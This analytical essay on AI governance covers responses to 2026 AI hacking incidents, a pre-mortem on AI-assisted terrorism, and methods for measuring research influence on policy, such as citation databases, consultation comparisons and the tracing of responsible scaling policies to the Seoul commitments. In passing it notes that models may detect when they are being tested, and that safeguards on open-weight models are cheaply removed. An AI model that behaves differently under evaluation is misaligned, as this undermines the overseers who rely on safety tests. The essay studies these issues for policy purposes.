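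Sceptics blamed the same incidents on bad engineering. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an October editorial, attributes them mainly to poor oversight and to flaws that companies could have fixed with standard security methods. It adds that the hacking used familiar techniques in faster or more sophisticated ways. Even if both points are true, they are not very reassuring. If companies with so much money and expertise failed to apply standard methods, there is little reason to assume they will do so next time.

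The editorial also cites the International AI Safety Report to show that experts have reached no consensus on extinction. That is correct, but the February edition covers research from before the incidents, so it can't show how experts reacted to them. The lack of consensus also doesn't mean experts agree that extinction is unlikely. The editorial adds that newer models often do better on safety tests, but those results are weaker evidence of safety if models can detect when they are being tested.

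Company warnings are hard to interpret as well. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they gained from making their products sound powerful. A slower race would also help them while they struggled to finance and build data centres. Casper and colleagues had mainly feared that the industry would deny risks to avoid regulation, but by late 2026 officials also had to consider that it might exaggerate them. Anthropic's warning to investors about an "existential threat to humanity" is especially weak evidence, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong.

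The incidents most clearly affected the argument about process rules. People who reject the talk of extinction now ask for much of what Casper and colleagues proposed. The Korea Times sees no reason for panic but calls for Congress to make companies disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. GZERO Media predicts that AI will do serious damage but not end civilisation, and it calls for regulation. Breakthrough Journal's two writers, long-standing critics of predictions of technological doom who claim no expertise in AI, accept that governments must deal with the real risks.

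The Korea Times wants the disclosures to be confidential, to protect trade secrets and keep useful information from attackers. Bommasani's group had argued for public disclosure in many cases, because journalists, academics and campaigners often discover harms first. Casper and colleagues wanted the authorities to get full documents and everybody else to get edited ones. If all disclosures were confidential, outside researchers would know little more about the next break-in than they knew about Bing Chat.

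The agreement does not extend to slowing AI down. President Trump rejected that idea in September because he feared China would take the lead. At the White House, the companies accepted only voluntary controls and audits.

### What researchers did next

Think tanks changed their priorities quickly. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* approved of the summits' move away from existential risk for the time being. It argued that policymakers and researchers needed to understand the larger threat but should spend most of their effort on more urgent problems. Brookings returned to the subject several times in September 2026. In *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026), scholars from across the institution discussed whether the threat was real and whether regulation could prevent it.

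Their colleagues did not simply adopt the alarm. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan considered whether fears of extinction were drawing attention away from immediate threats. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler examined the companies' incentives and how to make AI laboratories take decisions in the public interest. So the break-ins changed what these scholars were discussing, but it is harder to establish whether they changed anybody's conclusions.

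At Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper and others studied a narrower danger, a major terrorist attack carried out with AI's help. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the recent incidents had not prompted the work. The researchers called the study a "pre-mortem", which means imagining that a disaster has already happened and working out what would have led to it. They counted an attack as major if it caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They took these thresholds from existing frontier AI laws, so officials can connect the findings to duties that some companies already have.

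Casper expects most of the danger to come from poorly protected closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests, and can also monitor conversations and block suspicious users. Casper thinks these measures work well together. But users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Casper said a search on Hugging Face turned up 15,000 models that people had altered this way.

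Open-weight models are valuable to researchers and companies with little money, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer cannot recall one after releasing it. A rule strict enough to stop the most dangerous releases might also take useful tools away from these researchers and companies.

A pre-mortem is one answer to the lack of precedent, but it depends on its authors' assumptions about how an attack would happen. Casper was more confident about hacking than about biological and chemical attacks, on which there is less open research and no major incident so far. Open-weight models have usually been about six months behind closed ones, so he thought that one might match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, a prediction that others can check.

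## How influence can be measured

Several methods can provide evidence that researchers influenced a government, but all of them can mislead. One can count how often official documents cite research, or compare what experts asked for with what the government published. One can also reconstruct who knew and did what, and when, which political scientists call process tracing.

### Counting citations

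Citations are the easiest evidence to collect, because software can do most of the collecting. The main tool is Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019. It gathers public documents from the websites of selected organisations and searches each one for text that looks like a reference. It then looks for a matching title and year in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications and their permanent identifiers (DOIs). By June 2025 the database held about 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources, according to Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*.

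Overton defines policy documents as anything written mainly for or by policymakers and published by an organisation that concentrates on policy. This includes think tank reports as well as white papers and parliamentary transcripts. If a think tank analyst cites a friend's article in a report, the article gains a policy citation even if no official reads the report.

Murat and colleagues found at least one scholarly reference in 31% of think tank documents but in only 4.7% of government ones. Think tanks publish 6% of the documents in the database, but these figures imply that they publish about a quarter of those that cite research. A study of what governments cite should therefore exclude think tanks, which the database allows.

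Overton's coverage is also uneven. American sources supply 40% of the documents, and Asia, Africa and Latin America are underrepresented. English-language documents make up 67% of the total but contain 83% of the scholarly references, partly because the software works best on Western reference styles and handles local literature without DOIs poorly. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues, 2022) cited an earlier finding that mainland China was largely missing. Overton has since added Chinese documents, but most come from local governments, and it often fails to match their references. As a result, a researcher who influenced the Chinese government could easily score lower than one mentioned twice by a Brussels think tank.

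Few computer science papers appear in these counts. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) checked more than 18 million papers from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.9% in mathematics and computer science. A low share is expected because most computer science papers have no bearing on policy. But the method also misses papers without DOIs, and much writing on AI policy first appears as preprints or think tank reports.

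Policy documents are also slow to cite research. By June 2020, they had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 and 0.8% of those from 2019. Szomszor and Adie (2022), in *Overton*, put the average age of a cited paper at about ten years. The first AI summit took place in 2023, so a count made now would miss most of the citations that research from the summit years will eventually receive.

Szomszor and Adie also tested whether policy citations match expert judgements of influence. British universities submit case studies of how their research has affected the world outside academia, and expert panels grade them. The two researchers compared the 2014 grades with how heavily policy documents had cited the research behind the case studies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, the best result for computer science was 0.30. They found no statistically reliable relationship for law or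 for politics.

The test was a little unfair to Overton because the panels also rewarded commercial and cultural effects that would not appear in policy documents. However, the company that runs Overton paid for the study and employed one of its two authors, so it had no obvious reason to make the database look bad.

The main problem is that a citation does not show how the research affected policy, and better software would not solve it. An official may cite a paper to support a decision that the minister has already made, which is the symbolic use that Weiss described. Another may cite the paper to disagree with it. It is just as easy to miss influence that left no citation. The British government did not name the sources of its 2023 definition of frontier AI. If the July 2023 paper on frontier regulation was one of them, it may have helped to set the scope of an international summit without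 being cited.

Bornmann and colleagues suggest that ideas also pass through several documents before they reach legislation, starting with scientific assessments, then policy briefs and government reports. If AI research travels the same way, a ministry might cite the International AI Safety Report for a finding about biological weapons instead of citing the original experiment. Citation counts would then credit people who summarise research more than people who do it.

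### Comparing requests with the final text

Comparing texts can reveal influence that nobody acknowledged. A researcher can list what experts or companies requested and look for the same ideas in the law or plan that followed, as with California's report and SB 53. This works better when the requests are public and dated, as they were when the Trump administration prepared its AI Action Plan.

The White House collected suggestions from 6 February to 15 March 2025 and then published 10,068 responses. In *The People Have Spoken*, three Harvard researchers analysed the responses and read 45 of them closely (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). Of those 45, 31 came from technology companies, their investors and industry associations, three from other large companies, and 11 from universities, professional bodies, advocacy groups and think tanks.

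They had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort the full set. It discarded 485 responses as unserious, off-topic or too vague. It then labelled the rest by type of organisation and gave most of them two of six "worldviews":

- **Accelerationists** want speed and few rules.
- **Responsible AI advocates** stress fairness, documentation and human oversight.
- **Open AI innovators** want developers to share models and data.
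- **Safety advocates** worry about catastrophic risks.
- **Public interest AI** supporters put rights and public welfare first.
- **National security hawks** see AI as an asset in competition with other countries.

In an early trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of organisation about 99% of the time and on the worldview about 85% of the time. The labels were therefore fairly consistent, but two models can make the same mistake. The instructions also built in a bias, because they required the model to label as a national security hawk anyone who emphasised American leadership in a global race, even if the response also discussed managing risk. This rule could have mislabelled safety researchers, who might well have begun with China when trying to persuade the White House in 2025.

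Later work by Carvão and a different group of co-authors gives another reason for caution. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) used six commercial models to score how strongly various policies emphasised different goals. The scores for California's SB 53 on safety and security ranged from 50 to almost 79. A study that used only one of those models would not have shown this disagreement.

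The groups also differed greatly in size. Of the responses that were kept, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". That last group included private individuals and civil rights organisations, but also trade associations, banks and PepsiCo. Its average view therefore means little, and the close reading of 45 responses is more informative.

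The close reading showed that companies wanted different things. OpenAI and Meta wanted light regulation and no patchwork of state laws. IBM and Microsoft preferred voluntary standards and documentation. Anthropic wanted compulsory tests if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for legally enforceable bias audits. Another 463 responses, which got only one label, mostly condemned the direction of AI development, often on the grounds that training on creative work was theft.

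Carvão and colleagues call the responses a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, but the responses cannot be representative because people chose whether to write. How a government runs a consultation also affects who responds. *Lost in Translation*, a 2025 study of AI consultations in three countries, reports that Colombia's science ministry accepted comments for about a week, through an online form that it advertised on its own websites and social media. People who did not follow the ministry had little chance to submit requests that researchers could later compare with a policy.

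The Harvard study does not show whose requests the White House granted, because the researchers finished it in June 2025, before the White House released its AI plan on 23 July. Readers can roughly compare the requests in the study with the plan's section headings.

| Request | Who made it | Heading in the plan | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer rules | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" | Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI before anyone commented |
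| Support for open models | Meta, IBM | "Encourage Open Source" | Several companies and associations asked for this, so no single one can claim it |
| Stricter export controls | Anthropic | "Strengthen AI Compute Export Control Enforcement" | Many in Congress already wanted to keep advanced chips from China |
| Government testing of models | Anthropic | "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" | The Commerce Department already had an institute for testing |

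Anthropic seems to do well by this measure, but the day after the plan came out, Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI Action Plan* (2025) quoted the company as still calling for strict export controls and transparency standards. The administration had addressed the subjects Anthropic raised without granting all its requests. Comparing headings can easily make such a partial result look like a success.

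Measured influence also depends on which text is treated as final. The plan did not bind federal agencies, but three executive orders Trump issued with it did, as IAPP's *AI in every home* explains. They covered permits for data centres, exports of American AI, and "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Looking only at the plan would miss that a company that wanted data centres built faster got a binding order, while one that wanted more testing got only a section in the plan.

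### How little a resemblance can prove

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, drew a much stronger conclusion from the plan. "Big Tech got exactly what it wanted," she said in a comment the institute published as *Trump AI plan rips the brakes out of the car*. The plan's emphasis on deregulation supports her, but the large companies wanted different things, so it could not have given all of them exactly what they wanted. Meta opposed export controls on open models, for instance, while Anthropic wanted formal restrictions on powerful models outside allied countries.

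The dates also weaken the claim that the companies' responses caused the resemblance. Trump's order for the plan, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", came on 23 January, two weeks before the consultation opened. NITRD, the government office that published the responses, said the plan would keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Many companies gave the kind of answer the White House had told people it wanted.

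The industry may still have influenced the plan by persuading Trump's advisers long before January. The comparison would miss this because it starts with the consultation. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* lists David Sacks, a technology investor who had become Trump's AI adviser, among the plan's three authors. If he already shared the industry's views, companies could have had a great deal of influence even if nobody in the White House read their responses.

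A resemblance between a think tank's recommendations and a government plan is usually weak evidence of influence. Suppose a think tank recommended more testing of AI models, and we put the chance that it influenced the plan at 20% before reading the plan. The plan would have a section on testing 90% of the time if the think tank had influence, and 60% of the time if it had none, because many other people want more testing too. Finding that section therefore raises the probability of influence only from 20% to about 27%.

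The odds of influence start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 90 ÷ 60 gives odds of 0.375, so the resemblance raises the probability of influence only slightly, from 20% to about 27%.

Suppose the think tank also proposed that companies report accidents within 17 days, and the plan contains the same odd deadline. This match might occur 50% of the time if the think tank had influence but only 1% of the time otherwise. It therefore multiplies the odds of influence by 50, from 0.25 to 12.5, which raises the probability to about 93%. These numbers are invented, but they show why copying an unusual detail, or even a mistake, is better evidence of influence than agreement on a popular idea. Most advice on AI policy consists of popular ideas, such as transparency, testing and incident reporting.

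### Tracing one idea to the Seoul commitments

In process tracing, researchers look beyond the texts to the people who wrote them. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two useful tests. A claim that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out. For example, the claim that officials used an idea fails if they had not yet heard of it. "Smoking gun" evidence, such as a draft with a researcher's suggested wording in the margin, strongly supports a claim, but the claim may be true without it.

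Responsible scaling policies are a good case to trace because the idea started with a small research group and led to promises by some of the world's largest companies. In September 2023, ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests what AI models can do, proposed that each developer state in advance which capabilities it could handle safely with its existing protections. If a model exceeded those capabilities, the developer would have to improve its protections or pause.

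Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September, a week before METR set out the idea publicly, but Anthropic's announcement credited METR with originating the approach. Companies seldom credit others for ideas of their own, so this is good evidence for the first link. Publication dates alone would have wrongly suggested that METR copied Anthropic.

On 27 October, a few days before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a paper called *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*. It described nine practices that developers might adopt, and the first was "responsible capability scaling". The claim that METR influenced this paper passes the hoop test easily, because Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce had announced in September that it was working with METR. Paul Christiano, one of the taskforce's advisers, had also founded the research centre that METR was then part of.

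Officials could also have taken the idea from Anthropic, whose policy was already public. The government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke about responsible scaling at Bletchley. So although the idea probably came from METR, it is less clear who brought it to the officials.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not. Each company was to publish its framework by the Paris summit. The October paper likely influenced the commitments, since the British government published the paper and later co-hosted Seoul and announced the commitments with South Korea.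 But the negotiators' drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who proposed the thresholds or the promise to stop.

| Link | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From METR to Anthropic's policy | Documented | Anthropic credited METR |
| From METR to the British paper | Probable | A nearly identical term, and earlier contact between METR and the taskforce |
| From the British paper to the Seoul commitments | Probable | The same government was involved, and the content is similar |
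| Who proposed the thresholds and the promise to stop | Unknown | No public drafts or minutes |
| From Seoul to the later company frameworks | Probable | Several companies published just as the deadline arrived |

The commitments made at the Seoul summit cannot explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind first published their frameworks, because all three had done so before the summit, Google DeepMind only four days before. The commitments are a much more plausible explanation for the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. By METR's count, 12 companies had published a framework by March 2025, but some of the 16 original signatories still had not.

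The companies helped develop the researchers' idea and shape the commitments. Anthropic turned METR's proposal into a working policy, which gave officials an example to cite. Because the commitments were voluntary, the companies could refuse any wording they disliked, and the final text let each company choose its own thresholds. Those that already had frameworks gave up little by signing and could expect competitors to take on similar work. Some may also have hoped that voluntary promises would make governments less eager to introduce licences.

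The idea also had sources outside METR. In May 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and non-profits had proposed that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to continue training or release them. Christiano co-wrote the proposal. Without METR, the companies might have arrived at something similar, perhaps without a commitment to stop. Interviews could help clarify METR's influence. Henry de Zoete, who helped negotiate the Seoul summit for Britain, would probably know whether the officials started from METR's proposal, a company's policy or their own text.

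People who use process tracing usually choose a success and work backwards, which can produce a tidy story in which every meeting leads to the next. Interviews can make this worse because participants remember their own contribution best. One safeguard is to trace a failure from the same period in the same way.

Licensing is a suitable comparison for responsible scaling. Its supporters, who included RAND's leaders and two senators, had access to government at least as good as METR's access to the British taskforce. Yet neither the Seoul commitments nor Biden's executive order required a licence. Access and good timing were evidently not enough. Responsible scaling also required no legislation, and a large company had already adopted it. A history of the Seoul commitments that left out the failure of licensing would probably give the researchers too much credit.
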